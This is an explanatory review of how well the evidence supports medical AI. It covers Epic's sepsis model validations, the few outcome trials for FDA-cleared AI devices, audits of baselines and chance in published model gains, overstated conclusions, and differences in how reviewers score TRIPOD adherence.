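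In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

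Much of the gap between the two figures came from what each side counted as success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. That is the right way to treat usual care as the baseline, because an alert adds nothing when the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which is a form of target leakage, since an antibiotic order shows that a doctor already suspects an infection.

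*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that other hospitals found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it uses decision trees, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic itself reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

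Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, and this time the results supported the vendor's figures. The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

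The old version has fixed weights, while the new one was tuned locally at all four sites, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the new design. A hospital deciding whether to upgrade can still use the comparison. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

Despite a high AUROC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. For warnings of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff have to check 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

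The AUROC also depends on whether researchers count hospital visits or individual scores, which the model recalculates every 15 minutes. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Wong and colleagues got 0.90 when they counted each visit once. They got 0.76 when they counted every score separately and asked whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay. Doctors and nurses see the stream of scores, so the lower figure is arguably closer to their experience. A team that compared its own model's per-visit AUROC with a rival's per-score AUROC would report a gain that came from the counting method.

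All these figures exclude people who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because early scores without a blood count are unreliable. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches at most about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study defined sepsis partly by antibiotic and culture orders, which an alert can prompt a doctor to place. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and the old one had already been sending alerts. They did not set out to measure whether the alerts save lives, and they call for research on that.

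### AI devices and patient outcomes

Few AI devices on the American market have public evidence of an effect on patients. In their August 2026 paper, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for such evidence for all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, a category that included death, major illness, readmission, quality of life and the ability to manage daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

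Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the usual regulatory route, 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older device may never have had a trial. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to pay for a comparison with usual care, and the software might have changed by the time a trial ended.

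The figure of three doesn't mean that the other 1,354 devices are unsafe or don't work, as *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out. It also doesn't mean that they were untested. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes an analysis of 903 devices, of which 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Among AI devices for orthopaedic surgery, 69% had a retrospective analysis of clinical data and 9% had a formal clinical trial, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026). Such studies mostly measure accuracy, so they can support a claim that a device reads scans well but not that patients end up better off.

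The search can also miss trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the summaries that accompany FDA clearance, some of which weren't fully accessible. A summary can't link to a trial that began after it was written, which is when independent researchers are most likely to test a commercial product. A separate automated search of PubMed could catch later papers only if the record named the product or manufacturer and used one of a fixed set of outcome terms. Many trial abstracts describe the software only as "an AI system".

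The search covered only the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so it may also have missed trials in other countries. Four of the ten trials that Nagendran and colleagues found in 2019 were in the Chinese registry. Manufacturers' unpublished studies don't appear in any registry.

The count also depends on how a patient-centred outcome is defined. MASAI's main outcome, cancers found after a clear screening, matters a great deal to the women concerned, but it isn't death or disability, and a strict reviewer could classify it as a measure of screening accuracy. Some authorised software, such as a program that sharpens images, was probably never going to have a measurable effect on survival, so 1,357 is too large a denominator for judging how many devices should have had an outcome trial.

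Even if the search missed nine trials for every one it found, the total would be 30 devices, or about 2%. So although the count is a poor estimate of how many trials exist, it is good evidence that they are rare. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't count trials for devices without AI, so their figures can't show whether trials are rarer for AI devices than for other medical devices.

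## Audits of the gains claimed in published papers

Two recent audits examined how well published gains are supported. In October 2026, Feng studied models that combine several kinds of data, focusing mainly on the baselines they were compared against. A 2025 study of medical imaging papers mainly tested whether the claimed gains could be due to chance.

### How Feng chose and coded 177 studies

The older studies in Feng's audit come from a systematic review of 97 papers, in which models combining several data sources beat single-source models 91% of the time. To cover later work, Feng repeated the review's search for papers published from late January 2025 to the end of September 2026.

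The language model GPT-5.6 screened the 926 records from this search by title and abstract. It accepted 386, accepted 153 at first but rejected them on a second look, and rejected 387 both times. Feng drew random samples of 120, 25 and 25 records from these groups, judged the full papers, and found 83, 8 and 5 eligible studies. The estimates weight each study by the number of records it represents, about 3.5 in the accepted group and 17 in the twice-rejected group.

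Because rejected records could still enter the sample, the language model's mistakes make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. However, the five studies from the twice-rejected group carry about a fifth of the weight in every estimate for the recent period. Only one of those five had complete benchmarking (a separately fitted model for every data source), compared with 46 of the 83 in the accepted group. Weighting lowers the share of recent studies with complete benchmarking from 52% to 46%.

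The baseline for each study was the strongest model that used only some of the combined model's data sources. Feng also recorded which of nine kinds of evidence each paper contained, such as an external test of the gain. Feng coded the studies alone, and the second reviewer recoded only a fifth of them. The two agreed on whether benchmarking was complete in 33 of 35 studies, and agreement on how strongly authors had claimed clinical value was 86%. The data are available only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the other studies' codes.

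### How large the gains were

The combined model outperformed the strongest comparison model in an estimated 89% of studies. About a fifth of the studies that reported AUROC for both models had a gain of 0.10 or more, and 7% had no gain. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than chance.

Most of the studies were too small to measure a typical gain precisely. The median test set had 217 patients in the older studies and 150 in the recent ones. Under the assumptions used earlier (half the patients have the disease, and the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.6), the 95% confidence interval for a gain measured on 150 patients extends about 0.06 either side, which is more than the median gain of 0.042. Fewer than half of the papers reported a confidence interval or a test for the gain itself.

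The mean gain was 0.046 in studies with complete benchmarking and 0.080 in the others. Feng fitted a regression to the 110 studies with a known test-set size, adjusting for that size, period and whether both models had been tested on external data. Gains were still 0.030 smaller with complete benchmarking (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056).

The difference barely changed when Feng left out preprints, methods papers or the 18-patient study. A regression on the median gain instead of the mean also put it at 0.026, but the interval ran from 0.077 smaller to 0.026 larger. The evidence is therefore better for a difference in the mean gain, which a few very large gains can pull up, than for a difference in the median gain.

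Some of the studies with incomplete benchmarking will have had a reasonable baseline, such as the model a hospital already uses. Authors who fit fewer models may also work on different diseases or data, and a regression with four variables can't adjust for all of these differences.

### What would have happened without the strongest baseline

Feng's second analysis avoids this problem by staying within each study, so the disease, patients and combined model don't change. For 78 completely benchmarked studies, it calculates the gain each would have reported had it left out one of the single-source models. Leaving out the strongest one would have raised the average gain from 0.046 to 0.108.

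Removing the strongest baseline can never shrink a gain, so only the size of the change was uncertain in advance. The average gain more than doubled. If the authors had fitted only one single-source model, picked at random, the average gain would have been about 0.081. That nearly equals the 0.080 in the incompletely benchmarked studies, as one would expect if authors often choose a single baseline without knowing which source is strongest. The similarity is not evidence that anyone left out a strong model on purpose.

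Many studies use a model of routine clinical data, such as age and laboratory results, as their only baseline. Such a model was the strongest single-source model, or tied for strongest, in 27 of the 60 studies that had one. Using it as the only baseline would have raised the average gain by 0.044, but the median increase was only 0.007. A clinical baseline is therefore enough in about half of studies, but badly misleading in some of the others, where the scan alone did much better.

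Across studies, gains shrank as the baseline's AUROC rose:

| Baseline AUROC | Studies | Median gain | Median gain as a share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or lower | 16 | 0.127 | 32% |
| Above 0.70, up to 0.80 | 45 | 0.046 | 20% |
| Above 0.80, up to 0.90 | 48 | 0.042 | 28% |
| Above 0.90 | 18 | 0.023 | 38% |

These medians are close to what the formula for combining markers gives for a single marker with an AUROC of 0.70, but the studies used many different markers, so the match is partly coincidence. Baselines that scored low by chance in small test sets, as in the 18-patient study, probably contribute to the pattern too. The last column shows no steady fall, so readers need the baseline's AUROC next to each gain to compare gains across studies.

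### What recent authors check less and more often

The share of studies with complete benchmarking fell from 69.1% among the older studies to an estimated 46.0% among the recent ones, a drop of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 38). Recent models didn't combine more sources, which would have made complete benchmarking harder. Among models with two sources, the unweighted share with complete benchmarking fell from 65% to 48%. The audit doesn't identify the cause.

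The share of studies that reported net benefit or a similar decision analysis rose from 10% to an estimated 24%. An estimated 28% of studies that did not benchmark every source included such an analysis, compared with 16% of those that did. Decision analysis was especially common in papers with "radiomics" (measurements extracted from scans) or "nomogram" (a chart for calculating risk by hand) in the title. A combined model's net benefit can look good even if a cheaper single-source model would have done just as well.

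Only an estimated 4% of studies combined a decision analysis with calibration and external validation of the gain. Three of the 177 studies quantified the cost or burden of obtaining the extra data, such as the price of a scan. Twelve tested the trained model with a whole data source missing, as will often happen in a hospital where some patients never get the scan.

None of the 177 studies evaluated a model prospectively, that is, by generating predictions for patients as they arrived. In sixteen, the researchers recruited patients prospectively but ran the models afterwards. Given the sample sizes, up to about 4% of such studies could have a prospective evaluation that the audit missed by chance.

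### External validation and multicentre evidence

Feng found that studies with external validation did not have smaller gains. In the regression, their gains were 0.009 larger, with an interval from 0.013 smaller to 0.030 larger. This is mildly encouraging, because if most gains disappeared outside the original site, studies that tested elsewhere would probably have shown smaller ones.

However, Feng compared different studies, not the internal and external gains of the same study. Each study's gain came from its main test set, which could be internal even if the study also tested on external data. Authors may also be more likely to seek or publish an external test when their first results look good. The interval is also consistent with gains being 0.013 smaller in studies with external validation, which is nearly a third of the median.

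The result is even less informative about multicentre data. Feng did not record how many hospitals contributed patients, whether authors ranked all patients together, or whether the model could identify each patient's hospital. A study that pooled ten hospitals and reported one AUROC could have met Feng's other criteria even if its gain was inflated. Checking for this would require each study's pooled and within-centre gains, but many papers don't give enough detail to work these out.

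Gains were smaller in studies with larger test sets, by about 0.016 for every tenfold increase in patients. Selection of lucky results would produce this pattern, but the association was no longer statistically significant when Feng searched Embase, a second database, and added an estimated 73 eligible studies that the PubMed search had missed. With these studies added, the difference for complete benchmarking grew to 0.041, and the share of recent studies reporting each kind of evidence changed by at most 4.5 percentage points.

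Both searches found only papers with terms such as "multimodal deep learning" in the title or abstract. A paper that adds one blood marker to a risk score without using such terms falls outside the audit, so the audit's figures don't describe medical prediction models in general.

### How often a lead could be luck

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) covers 126 papers on classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, and 221 on segmentation. All are from the 2023 MICCAI conference, one of the main venues for research on medical image analysis. Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper, and two others settled disagreements.

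More than 80% of the papers had the top method's score in bold type, but few authors tested whether its lead could be due to chance:

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the cohort | 126 | 221 |
| Authors ran a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Median lead over the second-best method | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice score) |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with enough detail to calculate the probability of a false claim | 43 | 131 |
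| Probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The probability of a false claim is the chance, given the published results, that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first-ranked one. It can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method scored higher. To calculate it, Christodoulou and colleagues needed the size of the lead, the size of the test set and model congruence, their measure of how alike the two methods' results are. In classification, congruence is the share of test images that both methods get right.

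For classification, the calculation starts from the two counts of discordant cases:

x₁ = n(a₁ − c)

x₂ = n(a₂ − c)

Here n is the number of test images, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first-ranked and second-ranked methods, and c is the congruence. Only the first-ranked method is right on x₁ images, and only the second-ranked method is right on x₂. The Bayesian step starts with all possible true rates equally likely and updates their probabilities using these counts. A computer then draws many pairs of true rates from the updated distribution. The probability of a false claim is the share of draws in which the second-ranked method is at least as good as the first.

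Suppose a new method classifies 80% of 500 images correctly and the previous best 79%. The probability depends heavily on the congruence:

| Both methods right | Only the new method right | Only the old method right | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (the lowest possible) | 105 images | 100 images | 36% |
| 67% | 65 | 60 | 33% |
| 74% | 30 | 25 | 25% |
| 77% | 15 | 10 | 16% |
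| 79% (the highest possible) | 5 | 0 | 2% |

The new method gets 5 more images right than the old one in every row. This lead is convincing only if the new method keeps almost all of the old one's correct answers and gets a few more images right.

Authors almost never report the congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five kinds of network on 12 other imaging tasks. The median was 67% and the quartiles were 47% and 83%. They used the median for every paper, and their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with each quartile.

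This estimate can be far off for a single paper, though. When the assumed share of images that both methods get right was impossible given a paper's accuracies, the researchers replaced it with the nearest possible value. For example, two methods that are each 90% accurate must both be right on at least 80% of images, so an assumed 67% becomes 80%. That implies the methods never fail on the same image. Real methods tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the estimated probability is too high. If both methods are less than 67% accurate, the replacement implies that the new method is right wherever the old one is, and the estimated probability is too low.

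In segmentation, each scan gets a Dice score instead of a simple right or wrong, so congruence is the correlation between the two methods' scores across scans. The calculation resembles an ordinary paired t-test:

probability = T[ √n × (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂) ]

T is the cumulative t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, m₁ and m₂ are the mean Dice scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations across scans, and r is the correlation. With 62 scans, a lead of 0.01 in mean Dice score, standard deviations of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.67, the probability is about 17%. Christodoulou and colleagues took the correlation of 0.67 from a public competition with 19 methods. They had to estimate most of the standard deviations because the papers rarely reported them.

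The segmentation claims looked stronger than the classification claims, although their test sets were much smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that a segmentation score summarises thousands of points in the image, so it gives more information about a method than a single right-or-wrong answer.

### Interpreting the 86%

The 86% figure for classification papers means that in about 37 of 43 papers, the chance that the second-best method is at least as good as the new one was above 5%, not that 86% of the claims are false. If a claimed lead has a 33% probability of being false, the new method still has a 67% chance of being better. The 5% limit works much like a one-sided significance test, so the result mostly shows that the evidence was too weak to settle which method was better.

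The 43 papers are a third of the classification papers. The others had no separate test set, or did not report the accuracy of two methods or the size of the test set. Nobody knows whether the claims in those excluded papers were stronger. All the papers come from one year of one conference, which emphasizes new methods over clinical use. The researchers published their code but kept their annotated list of papers private to protect the authors' reputations, so others can't check individual entries.

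In other ways the method is lenient, because it accounts only for chance in a fixed test set. It treats the baseline's score as fair even if the baseline was poorly tuned or its score was copied. It also doesn't correct for trying many versions of a method and reporting the best, which the researchers call a common cause of false claims. A 1-point lead that the method gives a 10% probability of being due to chance could still come entirely from tuning.

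### The Claims Reloaded toolkit

The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where several of the study's researchers work, has turned the method into an online toolkit called *Claims Reloaded*. Reviewers enter the numbers from a manuscript and get a report with the probability of a false claim. Researchers upload a file with one row per test case and one column per method, which contains the information that papers usually leave out.

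The researcher's route is much more reliable because the tool can calculate how often the methods agree instead of assuming it. In the 80% against 79% example, a reviewer who enters only the published figures can't tell whether the true probability is 2% or 36%. The reviewer should probably ask the authors for the two discordant counts.

According to DKFZ's *False claims estimator*, the tool currently supports only accuracy and Dice scores. It can't check a gain in AUROC, the measure behind most claims for prediction models, so authors still need DeLong's test or a bootstrap for that. DKFZ's *How does it work?* notes that people often regard estimates under 5% as robust, but the threshold depends on context. DKFZ's *Data consent* states that the server doesn't store uploaded files and deletes reports after 24 hours, which should matter to teams whose test data come from patients.

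### Machine learning against logistic regression

An older review, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), raised the same doubts about models built from tables of patient data. It collected 71 studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that compared logistic regression with methods such as random forests and neural networks. It excluded images and other very large kinds of data. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors.

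The reviewers found 282 comparisons and put five questions to each one:

- Was the validation biased, or the description of it unclear?
- Did the authors let the data choose the predictors for one method but not the other?
- Did they treat continuous predictors, such as age, differently?
- Did they give the two methods different predictors?
- Did they correct for a rare outcome in only one method?

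A comparison counted as low risk of bias only if the answer to all five questions was a clear no. The reviewers measured the gain on the logit scale, log(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), which has no ceiling at 1. Machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18) in the 145 low-risk comparisons and 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) in the 137 high-risk ones. If the regression has an AUROC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 gives machine learning an AUROC of 0.81.

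The split by risk of bias suggests that much of the apparent advantage of machine learning came from unequal comparisons. The most common problem was validation, which was biased or unclear for at least one method in 48 of the 71 studies. Often, researchers had tuned settings or chosen predictors using data from all the patients, including those used for validation. Flexible methods can benefit more from this leak than regression can, which inflates their apparent gain.

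The review's title overstates its evidence. If regression has an AUROC of 0.75, the confidence interval for machine learning in comparisons at low risk of bias runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, which allows for a gain of 0.03. The reviewers also didn't assess whether each method was implemented well. Only seven studies explored curved relationships in the regression, and not exploring them would favour machine learning. In at least half of the studies that used the most common machine-learning methods, it was unclear how the settings were chosen, and poor choices would favour regression. The published papers don't show which effect was larger.

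Later reviews have mostly found small or uncertain gains. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning, with three quarters of the studies at high risk of bias. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* found that machine learning predicted two outcomes slightly better than traditional scores in patients who had undergone a procedure to reopen blocked heart arteries. But every study was at high risk of bias, so the review can't show how the methods would perform in a fair comparison. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* applied the five questions to 12 studies and rated nine as low risk. In the other three, the two methods used different predictors.

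Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* against asking which method is best overall, because the answer depends on the number of patients, the number of predictors and the quality of the data. Tabular clinical datasets often suit regression because they are small and noisy and have few predictors. To perform stably, a random forest may need more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per predictor as a regression does. They also point out that the 2019 review could compare only AUROC, because 79% of the studies had not addressed calibration.

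Hu and colleagues' argument fits the experiments on health records described earlier, in which boosted trees with millions of features ranked first and logistic regression came near the bottom. The 2019 result applies to modest tables of patient data, and for papers on such tables it remains a good reason to include a well-built regression as a baseline. It is of little use for much larger datasets, since only 23 of its comparisons involved more than 100 predictors and all 23 were at high risk of bias.

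### Overstated conclusions

Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes findings look better than they are, intentionally or not. A weak comparison does more harm when the abstract presents its result as established.

*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examined 62 cancer papers from 2019. Of the 36 that built more than one model, 32 compared their models in the discussion section. None of the 32 had stated this comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients were needed to detect a difference. Twelve concluded that machine learning performed better than regression, often after comparing a flexible method with a regression that allowed only straight-line effects.

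Authors also compared their models with earlier published ones in 32 of the 62 papers, and concluded that their own was better in 19. Only one team tested the earlier model on its own patients. The others copied the AUROC from the original paper. This is the clearest evidence that copying a baseline's score has been normal practice in at least one field.

Dhiman and colleagues judged that 35 of the 62 papers contained a strong word, such as "superior", "accurate" or "novel", that the evidence didn't justify. Another team might judge differently, but recommendations for use are easier to check. In 11 papers the authors proposed that doctors start using the model, but none had measured its clinical utility and only three had assessed its calibration. *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 in all areas of medicine.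 In 21 abstracts the authors recommended using the model in daily practice, but in 20 of those cases they had not validated it externally.

These papers predate TRIPOD+AI, but Feng's audit suggests that strong claims are still common. In an estimated 74% of the recent studies, authors claimed that the model could be clinically useful, and in another 14% they claimed that it would improve care. Where authors had neither analysed decisions nor evaluated the model prospectively, the combined share was 86%, compared with 88% for all recent studies. So the amount of evidence seems to have had little influence on whether authors made such claims.

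The first category is broad and includes hedged statements such as "may help doctors", which are hardly false promises. The second category, claims of improved care, is more serious because none of these studies had measured patients' care. Such claims appeared in 4% of older studies and 14% of recent ones, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Feng added the Embase studies.

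Claims of improved care appeared in an estimated 32% of studies that included a decision curve, a plot of net benefit across thresholds, compared with 6.5% of the others. Feng suggests that people read such curves as evidence that care improves. A decision curve calculated from old records shows how much a model could help if doctors always acted on it at the chosen threshold. The trial of GPT-4 showed that doctors with access to an accurate system may gain very little from it.

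Feng proposes that journals ask authors to name the level of evidence behind any claim of usefulness, and reserve claims of improved care for studies that measured care or outcomes. Reviewers can also use the SPIN-PM framework to detect overstatement in prediction model papers. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, the protocol for a review of models used in intensive care, includes it alongside the usual assessment of bias.

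## Audits of prediction model papers against TRIPOD

A reader can check a claimed gain only if the paper reports enough about the models, the patients and the analysis. Reviewers assess this reporting by scoring published papers against TRIPOD. Their average scores for machine-learning papers range from 28% to 74%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they score.

### How reviewers score a paper

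To calculate adherence, reviewers first have to decide what counts as reporting an item, because most items cover several facts and a paper may include only some of them. The title item in the 2015 checklist covers the type of study, the patients and the outcome. "Predicting death after hip fracture" names the patients and the outcome but doesn't indicate whether the authors built a model or tested an existing one, so it scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

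Suppose 30 items apply to a paper, and it reports 12 fully, 12 partly and 6 not at all. An all-or-nothing rule, which counts only fully reported items, gives a score of 12/30, or 40%. Giving partly reported items half credit raises the score to 60%, and giving them full credit raises it to 80%.

Reviewers also leave out items that don't apply, so a paper may be scored on fewer items. If a reviewer decides that five of the six missing items don't apply to this paper, its score under the strict rule rises from 12/30 (40%) to 12/25 (48%). Some of these decisions are easy, since a paper that didn't update a model can't report how it did so, but others depend on the reviewer's judgement.

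Items with many parts are the hardest to complete under the all-or-nothing rule. If authors have an independent 80% chance of reporting each part, they complete a four-part item only 41% of the time.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in March 2026, should reduce these differences between reviewers. It updates a 2019 scoring form and divides the guideline into 37 main items and 136 elements. Some of the scoring rules are automated. The form has separate versions for papers that develop a model, evaluate one or do both, which settles many decisions about what applies. The developers refined the elements and rules in a pilot test. The reviews described below used other methods, so their totals are not directly comparable.

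### Machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019

In 2022 Andaur Navarro and colleagues published the main early audit of machine-learning papers. They searched PubMed for papers from 2018 and 2019, screened a random sample of about 2,500 of the 24,814 records and included 152 papers from all areas of medicine. Two reviewers scored each paper against the 2015 checklist under the all-or-nothing rule. If a paper described several models, they scored the first machine-learning model in its methods section.

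The median paper reported 38.7% of the items that applied to it, and the range was 13% to 65%. Reporting was best for the source of the data (98% of papers) and the study's limitations (95%). No paper had a complete abstract, 4% showed how many patients entered and left the study at each stage, 5% had a complete title and 6% fully reported the model's performance. A measure of discrimination such as AUROC appeared in 70% of papers, but only 12.5% reported calibration.

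A title met the TRIPOD item only if it included every required element. The outcome appeared in 91% of titles but the type of study in only 11%, so just 5% met the item.

The full model specification is the omission that matters most for claimed gains. Only 6 of the 116 papers to which this item applied gave one, so other teams could rarely run the model on their own patients. A team that wants to use an incompletely specified model as its baseline has to rebuild it, ask the authors for it or copy its AUROC from the paper. This probably helps explain why Dhiman and colleagues found so many cancer papers with copied results.

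### Covid-19 models scored on two checklists

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies with 71 models that predict outcomes in covid-19 patients. It included only studies that reported development, internal validation and external validation. The 22 machine-learning studies reported 28.4% of applicable items on average, and the 31 studies with conventional regression models reported 38.1% (95% confidence interval for the difference 4.1 to 15.4 points). No study had a complete abstract or fully reported a sample size calculation. One reviewer did most of the scoring, after agreeing with a second reviewer on more than 90% of judgements in a tenth of the studies.

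Partheniadis and colleagues scored the conventional studies on the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and the machine-learning studies on TRIPOD+AI, to avoid penalising regression papers for leaving out AI-specific details. They attribute the lower machine-learning score to timing, because TRIPOD+AI appeared in April 2024 and the papers date from 2020 to 2023. But the conventional papers are just as old, and the two groups differ in which checklist the reviewers used. The reviewers warn readers to interpret the overall comparison cautiously. They could have scored every paper on TRIPOD+AI, which covers regression too, or on the 2015 checklist, which was the only version available when the papers were written.

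The counts for each item allow a rough test of how much the choice of checklist mattered. Conventional studies reported 390 of 1,023 applicable items (38.1%) and machine-learning studies 255 of 899 (28.4%), which matches the two averages. Machine-learning studies reported 34% of the items that appear only in TRIPOD+AI, such as patient involvement and ethical approval, so removing these items lowers their score slightly, to 27.4%. Removing the items that appear only in the 2015 checklist lowers the conventional score to 35.8%, which leaves a gap of about 8 points.

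Four subjects that appear in both checklists account for the rest:

| Subject | Conventional studies, 2015 checklist | Machine-learning studies, TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | 28 of 31 | 5 of 22 |
| Performance measures | 15 of 31 | 0 of 22 |
| Overall interpretation | 30 of 31 | 0 of 22 |
| Supplementary information | 23 of 31 (one item) | 32 of 110 (five items) |

TRIPOD+AI is more demanding on all four. Authors have to justify their choice of data and performance measures, and discuss fairness when they interpret the results. The 2015 checklist had one item on supplementary information, which corresponds to five items in TRIPOD+AI, on conflicts of interest, the protocol, registration, data and code. A paper that mentioned only an online appendix could get full credit for the 2015 item without meeting any of these five.

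Without these four subjects, both groups score 29%. This test is crude because removing the largest gaps will shrink any difference, and other items changed too. It shows that the 10-point gap is weak evidence that machine-learning papers are reported worse than conventional ones, but not that the two are reported equally well. The evidence that papers score low on both checklists is stronger.

Authors used multicentre data for 62 of the 71 models in the review (87.3%), including at least 26 of the 35 machine-learning models. Yet the results table lists both TRIPOD+AI items on differences between hospitals as "not applicable" for every machine-learning study. The items' conditional wording makes that reading defensible, but it means that the 28.4% doesn't depend on whether authors checked if their model worked equally well at each hospital.

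### Why other reviews report 60% or 74%

Two recent reviews in other specialties found much higher adherence. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (Salama, Godinich et al., 2025) scored 28 studies of cancer patients against TRIPOD+AI and found average adherence of 60%, ranging from 48% to 73%. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) scored 19 studies against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and found median adherence of 74.2%.

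The cancer review also counts against the timing explanation. Its papers date from 2002 to early 2025, so nearly all appeared before TRIPOD+AI or within a few months of it. They still scored more than twice as high as the covid-19 papers on the same checklist.

The individual items suggest that the reviewers had different standards:

| Review | Papers | Checklist | Overall adherence | Complete abstract | Full model specification |
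|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 152 | TRIPOD 2015 | 38.7% (median) | 0% | 5% |
| Partheniadis and colleagues, conventional | 31 | TRIPOD 2015 | 38.1% (mean) | 0% | 13% |
| Partheniadis and colleagues, machine learning | 22 | TRIPOD+AI | 28.4% (mean) | 0% | 5% |
| Salama and colleagues | 28 | TRIPOD+AI | 60% (mean) | 100% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 19 | TRIPOD 2015 | 74.2% (median) | 74% | 53% |

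None of the 205 papers in the first two reviews had a complete abstract, but all 28 papers on sexual health did. Salama and colleagues probably gave credit for an abstract that covered the main points, while the other reviewers required every element. It seems unlikely that researchers in one small field write much better abstracts.

The spinal injury review had a middle category, "partially reported". It gave all 19 studies full credit for reporting performance, although few reported calibration. In the audit of papers from 2018 and 2019, only 9 of 152 received full credit for reporting performance.

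The choice of papers also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues excluded studies that gave too little detail about how researchers developed the model, which removed some of the worst-reported papers before scoring began. The cancer review included work that TRIPOD+AI wasn't written for, such as a study of how patients look for information about HPV. Some of the difference may also be real, since Covid-19 researchers were working in a hurry and journals were publishing their papers quickly.

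Other reviews found adherence to TRIPOD between these extremes. Partheniadis and colleagues cite medians or averages of 41% for machine learning in cancer and 46% for models in obstetrics. Nagendran and colleagues' review of studies comparing deep learning with clinicians found a median of 62%.

Higher scores did not indicate better studies. Every paper in both high-scoring reviews was at high risk of bias. Despite the 74.2% score, none of the 19 spinal injury studies justified its sample size, and the only one with external validation tested its model on 34 patients.

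### Calibration, usefulness and prospective testing

Counts for individual reporting items are usually more informative than a total score, because they show what readers can't check. Mazza, Neri and colleagues reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, published up to April 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026). They could extract an AUROC from 64. Calibration appeared in 38, some assessment of clinical usefulness in 37, external validation in 27 and prospective evaluation in 3.

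Even these figures overstate how well the papers reported calibration and clinical usefulness. Some of the 38 papers counted as reporting calibration contained only a brief remark that the model was well calibrated. "Clinical usefulness" included decision curves, but also online calculators and nomograms, which make a model easier to use but don't show that it is worth using. The reviewers rated the overall reporting of 41 studies as good, so at least three of those had no calibration results.

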